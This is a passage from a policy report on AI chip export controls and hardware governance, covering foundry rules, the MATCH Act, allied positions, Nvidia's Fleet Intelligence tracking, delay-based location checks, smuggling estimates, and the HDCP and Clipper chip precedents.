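With the maximum fine, f is 2, and the foundry accepts unless it thinks the chance of a penalty is at least 25%. At Seagate's rate, it would accept even if it were certain to be fined. TSMC has more to lose than this calculation includes, because its factories depend on American equipment and its largest customers are American. But a smaller foundry might find the calculation more persuasive.

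### The foundry rule of January 2025

Before the Sophgo case, the bureau told foundries to be suspicious of an order if the finished product would have high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. It later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the export limits, and that customers could misstate a chip's performance. In January 2025 it issued a new foundry rule and blacklisted 16 more companies in China and Singapore.

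Under the rule, a foundry or packager that exports a logic chip made with a 16/14-nanometre or finer process must presume the chip is a restricted AI chip for data centres, whatever the customer says. The exporter then needs a licence unless one of three kinds of company can vouch for the chip.

| Who vouches | Conditions | What the foundry can then rely on |
|---|---|---|
| An approved or "authorised" designer | The bureau has vetted the designer, or the designer is from Taiwan or a listed, mostly allied country and accepts reporting | The designer's own performance figures |
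| The foundry, if it packages the chip | It does the packaging outside China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo | Its own count of under 30 billion transistors in the finished package |
| An approved packager | The bureau has vetted the packager | The packager's count, with the same limit |

For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029 to allow for ordinary chips becoming more complex. Approval only lets the foundry accept the designer's figures. If those figures exceed the export limits, the usual licence requirements still apply.

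The Bureau of Industry and Security's first approved list had 33 designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon and Broadcom. A separate list named 24 packagers, including TSMC, Samsung, ASE and Amkor. A company with its headquarters or parent in China cannot join either list. Authorised status is a temporary arrangement for designers that the bureau has not yet vetted. They fill in a questionnaire, and the foundry sends the bureau quarterly reports on what it made for them. Warning signs include a freight company as the final destination and a customer who pays too much. The bureau's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) gave authorised designers until 31 December 2026 to apply for full approval. After that date, applying preserves authorised status for only 180 days.

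The rule would probably have stopped the Sophgo order. A Chinese designer could not have vouched for its own chip, and if a company not on the approved list had packaged it, nobody else could have vouched for it either. TSMC would have had to apply for a licence even if it had never suspected Huawei.

### What changed in November 2026

The presumption still stands, and designers in places that need a licence to buy advanced AI chips now have fewer ways to overcome it under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the change affects designers that are neither approved nor authorised, and the remaining ways depend on where the designer or its parent company is based.

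Some Chinese companies had been getting an independent packager to confirm that their chips fell outside US export controls (박, 2026, *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단*). After the new rule limited this practice, Samsung and TSMC told Chinese customers that some shipments would stop until US licences arrived. The Financial Times named Baidu's AI chip unit, Kunlun, and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, among Samsung's Chinese customers. Nobody has confirmed how many chips the pause covers. *TSMC and Samsung Pause Chip Shipments to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that TSMC also held back shipments to some designers outside China while it reviewed its compliance.

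Foundries began refusing shipments within days of the rule taking effect, so the checkpoint works quickly when a government requires it. It also catches many harmless chips, because processors for phones and cars use the same manufacturing processes as AI chips. Foundries can no longer avoid the licence requirement by showing that a chip is for something other than AI. An industry source told the Financial Times that Washington would probably license phone chips, but that the wait could seriously disrupt production.

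### Using the same checkpoint for a governance feature

The bureau could require foundries to presume that every powerful AI chip lacks the required feature. A foundry would then need a licence to deliver a chip unless someone showed that it had the feature. A January 2026 rule on AI chip exports to China is a partial precedent (Federal Register, 2026). Export permission under that rule depends on an independent test in the United States confirming each product's performance. The exporter must also certify that making the chips for China will not take foundry capacity away from American customers.

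For a feature built into the silicon, such as Petrie's security blocks, an accredited laboratory could inspect the designer's layout and confirm that the blocks were present and that no part of the chip could bypass them. It would then give the foundry a fingerprint of the approved file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the design. The foundry would compute the code for the file it received and refuse to make masks if the two codes differed. This avoids the contract problem because the foundry would not have to analyse the customer's secrets. After packaging, testers would check that sample chips stopped working without a valid licence, and the foundry's quarterly reports would give the regulator a count.

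No such scheme exists, and the laboratory's task would be much harder than the foundry's. The checkpoint would also be of little use for a location check in firmware, because the design file would look the same with or without that check.

A governance rule would need a limit based on AI performance, which the laboratory could measure but the foundry could not. If the regulator reused the transistor limit and required a licence check in every chip with more than 30 billion transistors, expensive laptops would need one too. Apple's M3 Max, a laptop processor from 2023, has 92 billion transistors, more than the H100. The present rule deals with such chips by relying on approved designers such as Apple to report the chips' performance.

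A foundry check could also cover chips that their designer never sells, such as most of Google's TPUs, because TSMC still has to deliver them to Google or its packager. However, export law gives the government little authority over chips made, packaged and used entirely in the United States. As more production moves to Arizona, the government would need a domestic law for the check to cover every chip.

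### Why a foundry would rather have a rule

TSMC makes chips for companies that compete with each other and does not sell chips of its own, so Nvidia, AMD and Google can all show it their designs without helping a rival. If TSMC decided by itself which governance features were good enough, a designer it turned down might suspect that a larger customer had influenced the decision. Foreign customers might also wonder what else TSMC would report to Washington. A legal requirement that applies to everyone, with an outside laboratory judging compliance, would protect TSMC from most of these suspicions.

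Refusing a small chip designer's orders would cost TSMC little, because its advanced lines are fully booked and other buyers would quickly take the designer's place. Refusing Nvidia's would cost far more, but Nvidia would have even stronger reasons to comply with the rule than TSMC would have to refuse its orders. The rule also benefits TSMC, because a clear test is easier to defend in an investigation than a judgement about a customer's honesty.

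Samsung's foundry business is at greater risk than TSMC. Its market share is less than a tenth of TSMC's, so customers such as Kunlun and ByteDance are harder to replace. Samsung also designs its own processors, so it cannot offer TSMC's neutrality. If TSMC alone refused to make chips without a governance feature, Samsung would be the obvious alternative for their designers. Both companies' factories use American technology, so a US rule would cover both and remove that option.

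Packagers gain business when a government accepts their statements as evidence, and they lose it when the government stops. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reports concern in South Korea that the November rule will hurt Samsung's foundry and Korean packagers. The approved-packager route had let them process orders from designers in other countries quickly, but Washington narrowed it because Chinese companies could order through shell companies in those countries. Packagers might welcome paid work testing governance features, but they would hesitate to buy equipment for it because the next rule could abolish their role.

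### Memory makers between two governments

Memory makers could help enforcement less by refusing sales than their market power suggests. US controls have restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China since December 2024, so refusing to supply Chinese designers whose chips lack a required feature would add little. The US government can also directly regulate the four American designers that buy most of the world's supply. Refusing sales would be most useful against a new designer outside both countries that had found a foundry willing to ignore the rule.

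That makes the direct cost small, but both Korean companies also have factories in China that need imported machines and spare parts. Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes ordinary memory in Wuxi and flash memory in Dalian. In 2025 the US government withdrew the standing permission that let both companies bring in American equipment, and it then approved shipments for 2026 only. It can therefore put pressure on the companies by threatening not to renew that approval.

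Beijing can also put pressure on memory makers. In 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying products from Micron, the American memory maker. It could do the same to Samsung or SK Hynix, or obstruct their factories in China, if they helped to enforce an American rule on chips. High profits from AI memory reduce the threat, but most of the memory they sell is still the ordinary kinds that Chinese phone and computer makers buy. A Korean company would find it easier to comply with a rule that its own government had also adopted, because Beijing could not blame the company alone.

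### Toolmakers and the MATCH Act

A toolmaker never handles AI chips, so it cannot refuse those that lack a governance feature. It contributes by slowing the growth of factories that would make such chips, especially in China. This is a pure loss of sales for the toolmaker, and most of the benefit goes to others. American designers face less competition from Chinese chips, and regulators have fewer uncontrolled chips to worry about.

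ASML expected China to supply about 20% of its revenue in 2026. China supplied about 40% of revenue at Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of machines that coat, etch and clean wafers, in the year to March 2025. Memory makers elsewhere may buy some of these machines, because they are short of factories. But cutting off Chinese customers gives them a reason to fund the development of Chinese tools, which could later compete with ASML's and Tokyo Electron's in other countries.

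US law already forbids American toolmakers from making many sales to China. They complain that if Dutch or Japanese companies can fill the order, they lose the business while the Chinese factory still gets its machines. The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware) is an attempt to close this gap. It would give allied governments 150 days to bring their controls into line with Washington's. If they did not, the United States would apply its own controls to their companies' tools (Faisal 2026, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*). It can do this because the machines contain American technology, such as the light sources ASML makes in San Diego.

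Among ASML's products, the act mainly targets immersion lithography machines, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026). These deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines are a generation behind EUV, which China already cannot buy. A factory can still use them to make fairly advanced chips by exposing each layer several times. The original bill would also have ended servicing for machines already in China, including repairs, software updates and training. In October, IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimated that up to $9 billion in sales was at risk.

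Negotiators then softened the servicing rules. Faisal reports that ASML would need US permission to service restricted tools in China, but would not be banned from doing so. The $9 billion estimate is therefore probably too high for the new version. A permission requirement is also more flexible than a ban, because Washington could grant permission on conditions, such as access to a factory's production records, and withdraw it later. But ASML and the Dutch government would have to accept a US office deciding whether ASML's engineers may visit a customer.

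Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the softened act would still ban the use of US technology in exports of several important tools that China can now buy. On the morning of 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that the law might be postponed until 2027. The defence bill's text came out later that day and included the act, so a delay looks less likely, although neither chamber had yet passed that text. If the president signed it by the end of December and the 150 days began then, allies would have until about the end of May 2027.

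### What the four allies want

The Netherlands has objected most strongly. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Dutch government called the act's reach over ASML's sales unacceptable between partners. Prime Minister Rob Jetten later called the draft "disproportionate and unacceptable" and planned to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in December. The objection is partly financial, but the Dutch also want to decide for themselves what a Dutch company may export. They restricted exports of immersion machines in 2023 and 2024 after negotiations with Washington. These objections predate the softened text, so the new servicing rules may have addressed some of them.

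Japan has the same interest in deciding its own exports, and in 2023 it also tightened controls on 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment. Tokyo Electron competes directly with American toolmakers, so Japan would want any new restriction to be just as strict for the American companies. Japan also relies on China for rare earths and other materials, which gives Beijing an easy way to retaliate. A Chinese embassy spokesman warned against "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains when Congress first moved in July to attach the three chip bills to the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

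Taiwan needs American military support and is home to the factories where a foundry check would happen. In *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China to align with US* (2026), The Business Times reports that in June 2026 Taiwan's government was considering such restrictions to match US policy. Its leaders were uneasy about limiting an industry that had given Taiwan the world's fifth-largest stock market. Exporting AI chips to China without permission was not then a crime in Taiwan. A governance rule would therefore have depended on TSMC's fear of American penalties, and Taiwanese prosecutors could have done little about a smaller company with no American business.

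South Korea has something to lose at almost every stage, through its chip packagers, Samsung's foundry, and its two memory makers' factories in China. Those factories need foreign engineers to service their machines, so the South Korean government would want Korean-owned plants exempted from any China-wide limit on tools. In return, it could offer more than any other ally except Taiwan, because Korean companies dominate high-bandwidth memory.

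A governance feature on its own would require less of the Dutch and Japanese than the MATCH Act does, because it would not cost ASML or Tokyo Electron any sales. But it would require cooperation for much longer. An ally can change an export list in 150 days, whereas inspectors would need access to its factories for as long as the chips were in production. Threats are a poor way to get that cooperation, and they encourage allies to replace American parts where they can.

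Chatham House sees inconsistent US policy as a further obstacle, because allies plan their industries around that policy. Washington scrapped the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, four months after issuing it. It then allowed H200 sales to China with a 25% tariff, while Congress was trying to tighten the controls. Hardened chip features could take years to develop, so an ally that agreed to require them would rely on US policy staying the same for much longer than it recently has.

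## Server makers, cloud companies and tracking after sale

A foundry or packager can check a chip before delivery, but its governance feature then has to work for years in a building someone else controls. The owner has to install the software that responds to location checks and keep the machine connected. The owner also has to admit inspectors, and to report chips that break, move or disappear, because broken and smuggled chips both stop responding.

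| What the owner has to do | What happens otherwise | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Install and enrol the tracking software | The chip never enters the records | The seller, by comparing enrolments with deliveries |
| Keep the chip reachable | The chip goes silent | Whoever runs the checks |
| Admit inspectors | Nobody can confirm that the records match the machines | The seller or a regulator |
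| Report faults, moves and losses | Smuggled chips are hard to tell from broken ones | The seller, from repairs and returns |

Tracking data are much more useful when owners report faults. Suppose that a tracking system covers 100,000 chips, that 5% of them (5,000) go silent in a year for harmless reasons, and that another 500 go silent because they were smuggled. An investigator who followed up a silent chip at random would find a smuggled one about 9% of the time (500 out of 5,500). If owners' reports explained nine-tenths of the harmless cases, only 500 of those would remain, and half of the unexplained silent chips would be smuggled ones.

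### What Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence collects

Nvidia's tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, depends on the owner at nearly every step. The owner installs a small program called an agent on each server and enrols it with a code from Nvidia's website. The agent sends data on power use, temperature, workload, memory errors and software versions to Nvidia's cloud service. Nvidia has published the agent's code so that customers can see what it collects, and says the agent cannot change a machine's settings.

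To identify a chip, the agent has it sign measurements of its firmware and sends them to the attestation service described earlier, which returns a pass or a fail. These checks run daily or whenever the owner asks. They work only on Nvidia's two latest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The tool also monitors the older Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, but does not attest them, even though the H100's hardware supports attestation. For Hopper chips, the records depend on software running on the owner's machine, and the owner could in principle alter that software to report a chip that is no longer there.

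The evidence of location is weaker. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* explains that a newly enrolled machine has no location until its owner assigns it to a "compute zone", which can represent a data centre, a state or a country. The zone therefore records only the owner's claim about where the machine is. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool also uses signal delays to judge whether chips are at authorised sites, but neither the guide nor Nvidia's technical announcement describes such a check. Nvidia may run one that it has not published, but until it explains the method, a regulator has little reason to trust a location that the owner could have typed in.

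The owner can see the records on a dashboard and download the inventory as a spreadsheet. Nvidia stores the data, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security can use them in audits, according to *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026). The service keeps data for 365 days by default, but the customer can change that period. Smuggling investigations can take years, so the most useful records might be deleted before an audit. Customers can also revoke their enrolment codes. Giving customers these controls is sensible in a voluntary service, but a compulsory one would have to withhold some of them.

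### From an option to a condition of buying

In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cited a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in the region had to register with Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool to become official Nvidia partners. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require the tool for all neoclouds outside the United States and continue to check customers' sites in person after delivery.

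The announcement gave no start date. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that the announcement also did not say which chips the requirement covers, what happens to a company that refuses, or whether Nvidia will share data with the bureau outside audits. It is also unclear how the requirement applies to companies such as IREN, an early user of the tool that is Australian but has its data centres in North America.

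Nvidia said the tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. No outside party has checked the figure, and Nvidia gave no total to compare it with, but its revenue allows a rough comparison. Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026) says that AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each. Suppose Nvidia earned as much as $100,000 per GPU in the quarter reported in November, including the network equipment sold with it:

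$107.6 billion ÷ $100,000 ≈ 1.1 million GPUs sold in the quarter

100,000 ÷ 1.1 million ≈ 9%

The tool therefore covered about as many GPUs as Nvidia sold in eight or nine days. At $50,000 per GPU, it covered less than five days of sales. A better test would be the share of GPUs at neoclouds outside the United States, since those are the ones the requirement affects, but that number isn't public.

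### What a signal delay can prove

A location check based on delay needs no label from the owner. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, and a challenge and its reply have to cover the distance twice:

greatest possible distance = 200 km per ms × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip answers in 8 milliseconds, it is at most 800 km away:

200 × 8 ÷ 2 = 800 km

A chip's reply time gives only its maximum distance from the server, and the chip may be much closer. Even this loose limit is useful for a server in Singapore. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is roughly 2,000 km away, so no chip there could answer in under 20 milliseconds. An 8-millisecond reply therefore rules out China, but a 25-millisecond reply could come from a chip in Hainan or from one in Malaysia with a slow connection.

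Real routes make the estimate coarser. GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026) gives the main reasons: cables go around mountains and undersea obstacles, congested networks delay data, and the equipment inside a data centre adds its own delay. GeoComply sells location services and wants Congress to require location checks, but these are well-known properties of networks. Suppose a chip is 300 km from the server in a straight line and 450 km along the cable, and the equipment adds 1 millisecond:

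(2 × 450 ÷ 200) + 1 = 5.5 ms

The measurement shows only that the chip is within 550 km of the server. Repeating it and keeping the fastest reply removes most of the delay caused by congestion, but not the delay caused by the length of the cable.

A second server narrows down the chip's location. If one server's measurement puts the chip within 800 km, and another server 1,200 km from the first puts it within 600 km, the chip must be where the two circles overlap. This area is at most 200 km wide along the line between the servers and about 710 km long across it. A third server, off to one side of that line, would shorten the area. According to research cited in AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, fewer than 500 servers could give good accuracy worldwide, which matches the top of CSIS's range.

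An owner can delay a reply but cannot make it travel faster than light, so GeoComply calls the method "uniquely resilient" to false locations. This is true as long as only the chip can sign the reply. Someone who extracts the chip's key can reply from the approved site while the chip is used elsewhere.

The best accuracy reported for the method is about 20 miles (32 km). Voltgrid News took this figure from a Tech Times article, which cited the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. At that accuracy, the check could not reliably tell nearby data centres apart, and could even confuse Singapore with Johor Bahru, just across the border in Malaysia. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles, which is compatible with a best case of 20 miles.

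Small timing errors explain both. An unexplained delay of a third of a millisecond in the round trip shifts the location estimate by about 20 miles, and a delay of a full millisecond shifts it by about 60. The foundation says that being accurate to within 60 miles is enough for "near perfect country-level accuracy". That is reasonable for telling Malaysia from China, but too confident for a data centre in northern Vietnam, where the error in a bad measurement may be larger than the distance to the Chinese border.

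### Signals compared with inspections

For *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise about the CSET study he wrote with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. The three researchers judged five kinds of check by whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and delay-based checks met all four criteria. Inspections by post or video, inventory software, and other ways of locating a chip, such as satellite positioning, were not secure enough. Fleet Intelligence, as its user guide describes it, is closest to inventory software, so it would probably fail the test unless Nvidia added a measured location.

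The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay-based checks. This result depends on how the researchers modelled costs and smugglers' behaviour, but such consistency would be surprising if the two methods were close in cost-effectiveness. The researchers still recommend inspections as a supplement, especially for following up suspicious results.

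An inspector does not have to examine every machine. If a share m of the chips is missing and the inspector asks to see n chips chosen at random from the seller's records, the chance of finding at least one missing is:

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

If 5% of a site's chips are missing, a sample of 59 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one missing, whether the site should hold 2,000 chips or 50,000. But the inspection covers only one day. GeoComply cites a report in The Information that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek used thousands of banned Nvidia chips that had passed inspection in other countries before smugglers dismantled the machines and shipped them to China. If that allegation is true, even a perfect inspection before the machines were dismantled would have found nothing wrong. A daily location check would have shown that the chips had stopped responding or were responding from too far away.

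### How many chips reach China

US court cases give the strongest evidence of diversion, although an indictment is only an allegation until it is tested in court. GeoComply lists three cases from the second half of 2025. In August, prosecutors charged two Chinese citizens over an alleged plot to send chips worth tens of millions of dollars to China without licences. In November, they accused two Americans and two Chinese nationals of conspiring to send thousands of Nvidia GPUs through Malaysia and Thailand. In December, they charged two businessmen with using "straw purchasers", buyers who conceal the real customer.

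In a far larger case in March 2026, prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Supermicro over an alleged scheme to divert servers to China through a buyer in Southeast Asia. The case concerns about $2.5 billion of servers. Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro.

Cases like these set only a minimum. Feldgoise says that indictments and journalists have revealed more than ten schemes, and that the total depends on how much remains hidden:

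total smuggling = known smuggling ÷ (1 − hidden share)

The total is twice what investigators know about if half is hidden, and ten times as much if 90% is hidden. Tavenner cites an estimate that the total was over 450,000 advanced chips in 2024 and 2025 combined. At the $36,000 to $50,000 per chip implied by the Action Fund's estimate for 2024, those chips would be worth $16 billion to $23 billion. Even if every server in the $2.5 billion case went to China, the case would account for at most about a sixth of that value.

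Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) use a different measure in *No Red Flags*, published by SemiAnalysis. They say their data show that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China, which is about 750,000 chips if each draws 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. This conversion is rough, and the two estimates may cover different periods, but both suggest that smugglers have moved several times as many chips as Fleet Intelligence covered in November 2026. According to GeoComply, Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated upper limits of 40% for smuggled chips' share of China's capacity for training AI models and 30% for their share of its capacity for running them.

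*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers to trace how restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China. Universities acquire some, and others pass through Southeast Asia. The paper also examines who owns an importer of $4.6 billion of chips that American officials were already scrutinising. A location check would help most with the Southeast Asian route, where the seller expects the chip to stay in one country, but it would not help with a chip that nobody enrolled before a university bought it.

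In testimony to the Senate on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, no longer disputed that smuggling was happening. Mollman reports that he also maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. In his written statement, Huang said he had not believed that Megaspeed, the Singapore-based customer under investigation, was diverting chips, and that Nvidia was still looking into it. His testimony supports the claim that diversion happens, but not any particular estimate of its size or any allegation against a customer.

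### What sellers and cloud companies gain by cooperating

Feldgoise points out that chips often pass from a server maker to a distributor and then to a reseller before they reach the user. Each seller may know only the next buyer. A server maker can refuse suspicious orders, but a rival that asks fewer questions can take the sale. A dishonest employee can gain from a diverted order while the company bears most of the legal risk. Server makers therefore have reason to want the same tracking duty to apply to all of them, especially if enrolment records would help show that they had acted in good faith.

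Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters report that US authorities secretly put location trackers in AI chip shipments they considered likely to be diverted, including some from Dell and Supermicro. A hidden tracker works without the buyer's cooperation, but it follows the box or server it is in, not the chip, and officials can use it only on shipments they already suspect.

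Resellers care more about delay. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, interviewed Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with its Asia-Pacific hub in Malaysia. Rudometkin supported extra safeguards against dishonest buyers, but said that honest customers who had passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". He would readily adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to use it helped his customers get approval. That is one salesman's view, but it fits the incentives, since the software is free and a reseller could lose a large order while an application waits. Only the US government can grant that approval, not Nvidia, and it would have to give enrolled buyers a faster decision for the incentive to work.

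Neoclouds have reason to accept the tool even if they dislike it, because most of their business depends on getting Nvidia's chips, and in a shortage they can't easily buy others. Some also benefit from the monitoring. Lambda, an American neocloud that tested an early version, praised the tool's warnings about failing GPUs. Lenders may also encourage neoclouds to accept it, because a company that borrows against its chips has to convince the lender that it still has them. But data on how busy a neocloud's machines are would be valuable to its competitors and to a supplier negotiating the next sale. An operator that secretly resells chips has the strongest reason to refuse the tool, and the requirement will be weak until Nvidia says what happens to operators that refuse.

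The largest cloud companies have their own inventory systems and enough bargaining power to resist sending operating data to Nvidia. Leaving them out of the requirement only slightly weakens efforts to stop smuggling, since their chips are the least likely to be diverted. It would weaken a governance rule on large training runs much more, because these companies own most of the machines capable of such runs.

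The buyers at the end of a smuggling route can delete the agent and keep using the chips, because Fleet Intelligence cannot stop a chip from working. They lose official support, and the missing reports may lead investigators to the company that sold them the chips. Neither is likely to deter a buyer already paying extra to avoid export controls. Tracking therefore mainly deters the companies in the middle, which could lose licences, loans and future orders.

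### The remote-access rule

A Chinese company can use a chip without smuggling it by renting a machine in another country over the internet. The chip stays where the seller lawfully shipped it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that might be running services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Its location would be the same in both cases. The article also says that tracking chips in real time is "simply not feasible at scale". That claim is less convincing, because a machine that already sends its operating data to Nvidia could easily send a signed reply each day.

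The US remote-access rule of November 2026, which also tightened the foundry checks, targets this gap. According to Martin, the Bureau of Industry and Security said it wanted to stop companies from evading existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. The rule requires a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Officials can use the licence application to ask who will use a machine before it is exported, since a later location check cannot show who is using it.

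The exporter has to get the licence, but buyers in the five countries bear much of the burden. An honest Malaysian neocloud may have customers waiting and loans to repay while its chips sit in a warehouse. Rudometkin worried that the rule could be "vilifying an entire region". A neocloud with a single data centre in Johor can't spread the cost of lawyers and customer checks over many sites, or put its next machines in another country, as a large cloud company can.

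Operators that rent to Chinese customers face a more direct problem. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia had already warned buyers about the legal risk of renting to them, and Nanos and colleagues describe suppliers and investors pulling back from China-related business. Nvidia is applying the rule worldwide and supports a law that would give it a firmer legal basis.

The rule also fits poorly with the main commercial argument for tracking. CNAS and the Action Fund expected better information about chips to let officials stop restricting whole countries, but in November 2026 buyers in Southeast Asia got both a tracking requirement and a country-wide licence requirement. The bureau could still reconcile the two by approving tracked sales quickly, but buyers would need to believe that the policy would last. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) says policy is more likely to fall somewhere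 between bargaining with China and strict enforcement than to follow either course, which gives a company planning a data centre in Malaysia little basis for predicting the rules it will face.

Even with quick approvals, enforcing limits on remote use would require customer records that Fleet Intelligence does not collect, because its agent reports only on the machine. The agent could show that a thousand GPUs had run at full power for three months, which might suggest a large training run, but the operator would still have to identify the customer, verify its ownership and keep the rental records for an auditor. A dishonest operator could name a shell company as the customer, just as a smuggler names one as the buyer.

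## Binding the firms through standards, licences and law

If only one chip designer adds a governance feature, it may lose customers to rivals that leave it out. Four arrangements could get many firms to adopt the feature at once: a shared standard, a private licence, easier export terms for chips with the feature, and a legal mandate. They differ most in what a firm loses by refusing.

| Arrangement | What a refusing firm loses | Who sets the terms | Main weakness |
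|---|---|---|---|
| Shared standard | Orders from buyers who insist on it | The member companies | Buyers may not insist |
| Private licence | Keys, parts or content that its product needs | Whoever owns them | Fails if the firm can manage without them |
| Easier export terms | Faster or larger export approvals | The government | Firms can go on selling under the old terms |
| Legal mandate | The right to sell wherever the law applies, plus fines | Legislature and regulator | Stops where the law's reach stops |

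A standard mainly reduces the work of cooperating. Caliptra, for example, saves each member from designing its own root of trust, but a designer can ignore it unless a large buyer insists. In the earlier game between two designers, suppose a standard saved 0.5 for each designer that included the feature. A designer would then score −2.5 by including it alone and +1.5 if its rival included it too. It would still do better by leaving the feature out, scoring 0 if its rival also left it out and +2 if its rival included it. Rewards and penalties can be combined to change that choice. Easier export terms worth 2 and a fine of 1.5 total 3.5, more than the 3 needed, even without the standard, to make inclusion the better choice whatever the rival does.

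### HDCP, a licence that equipment makers needed

HDCP (High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection) encrypts video sent over a cable, for example from a disc player to a television. Intel developed it, and an Intel subsidiary has licensed it since about 2000. An equipment maker signs a contract, pays fees and receives secret keys to build into its products. The contract requires the maker to hide the keys well and forbids it from selling devices that pass on unprotected copies.

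Film studios wanted protection for high-definition films, and the licence for making Blu-ray players required HDCP on the players' digital outputs. No law required televisions to have HDCP, but if a television maker refused the HDCP licence, its customers would see an error message or a blank screen when they plugged in a player.

In the original version, the licensor keeps a secret table M with 40 rows and 40 columns. Each device has a public number of 40 binary digits, half of them ones. It also has 40 secret keys, which the licensor calculates by multiplying the table by the public number. When a player with public number v meets a television with public number w, each adds up those of its own keys that the other's number picks out. The table is symmetric, so both get the same total:

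w · (M × v) = v · (M × w)

The two devices derive the encryption from this total, so a television without keys cannot decode the picture.

This arithmetic also made the system fragile. Each device's keys give one equation for every row of the table, and each row has 40 unknown numbers, so the keys from about 40 devices are enough to reconstruct the table and make new keys. Cryptographers pointed this out in 2001, and in 2010 someone published the table. The licensor could blacklist a stolen key, but anyone with the table could make another. HDCP was much less effective against determined copiers than against established manufacturers, which kept taking the licence because selling equipment with forged keys would have exposed them to lawsuits.

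AI chips have nothing like the protected film, because a chip's owner can train a model with their own data and software. The closest equivalent is a leading AI model. A developer could encrypt its model and release the key only to chips that passed remote attestation. A cloud company that wanted to host the model would have to buy such chips, but a laboratory that trained its own models would lose nothing by refusing them.

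The film studios also had power over every equipment maker. In AI hardware, Nvidia has the most to withhold, but it is one of the designers that a licence would have to bind. Nvidia can set conditions for its own customers, as it did when it told neoclouds outside the United States to use its tracking tool, but AMD and Google do not need a licence from Nvidia. If several designers agreed to shut out a rival that lacked the feature, they could face antitrust claims.

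The flaw in HDCP's key scheme is easier to avoid, because each H100 already has its own random key and stealing some keys does not reveal the rest.

### The Clipper chip, which buyers could refuse

In April 1993, the US government announced the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls with a secret algorithm from the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence agency. Every chip had its own key, and two government agencies each held half of it. An investigator with legal authority to tap a call could obtain both halves and decrypt the call. The telephone sent a block of data identifying the chip with each call, so investigators knew which key to request.

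Buying the Clipper chip was voluntary. The US government tried to create a market by ordering Clipper telephones for its own use and by making products with government-held keys easier to export than other strong encryption. Manufacturers that refused to adopt the chip lost little beyond these advantages. Customers could get encryption without government keys from foreign companies or as free software. Few private buyers wanted Clipper, and the programme had collapsed by 1996.

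Even people who used the chip could avoid the surveillance. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze found that the receiving chip checked the identifying block with a code of only 16 bits. A user could try random blocks until one passed, which took on average:

2¹⁶ = 65,536 attempts

The call stayed encrypted, but investigators could no longer use the block to find the right key. Petrie's licence check uses 128-bit numbers, which rules out this kind of guessing.

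The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, argues that a location check differs from the Clipper chip because it needs only software, cannot read the chip's data and would be openly run by companies. The first two points are right, but the third is weaker because successive drafts of the act would let the Commerce Department keep its own record of each exported chip's location and user.

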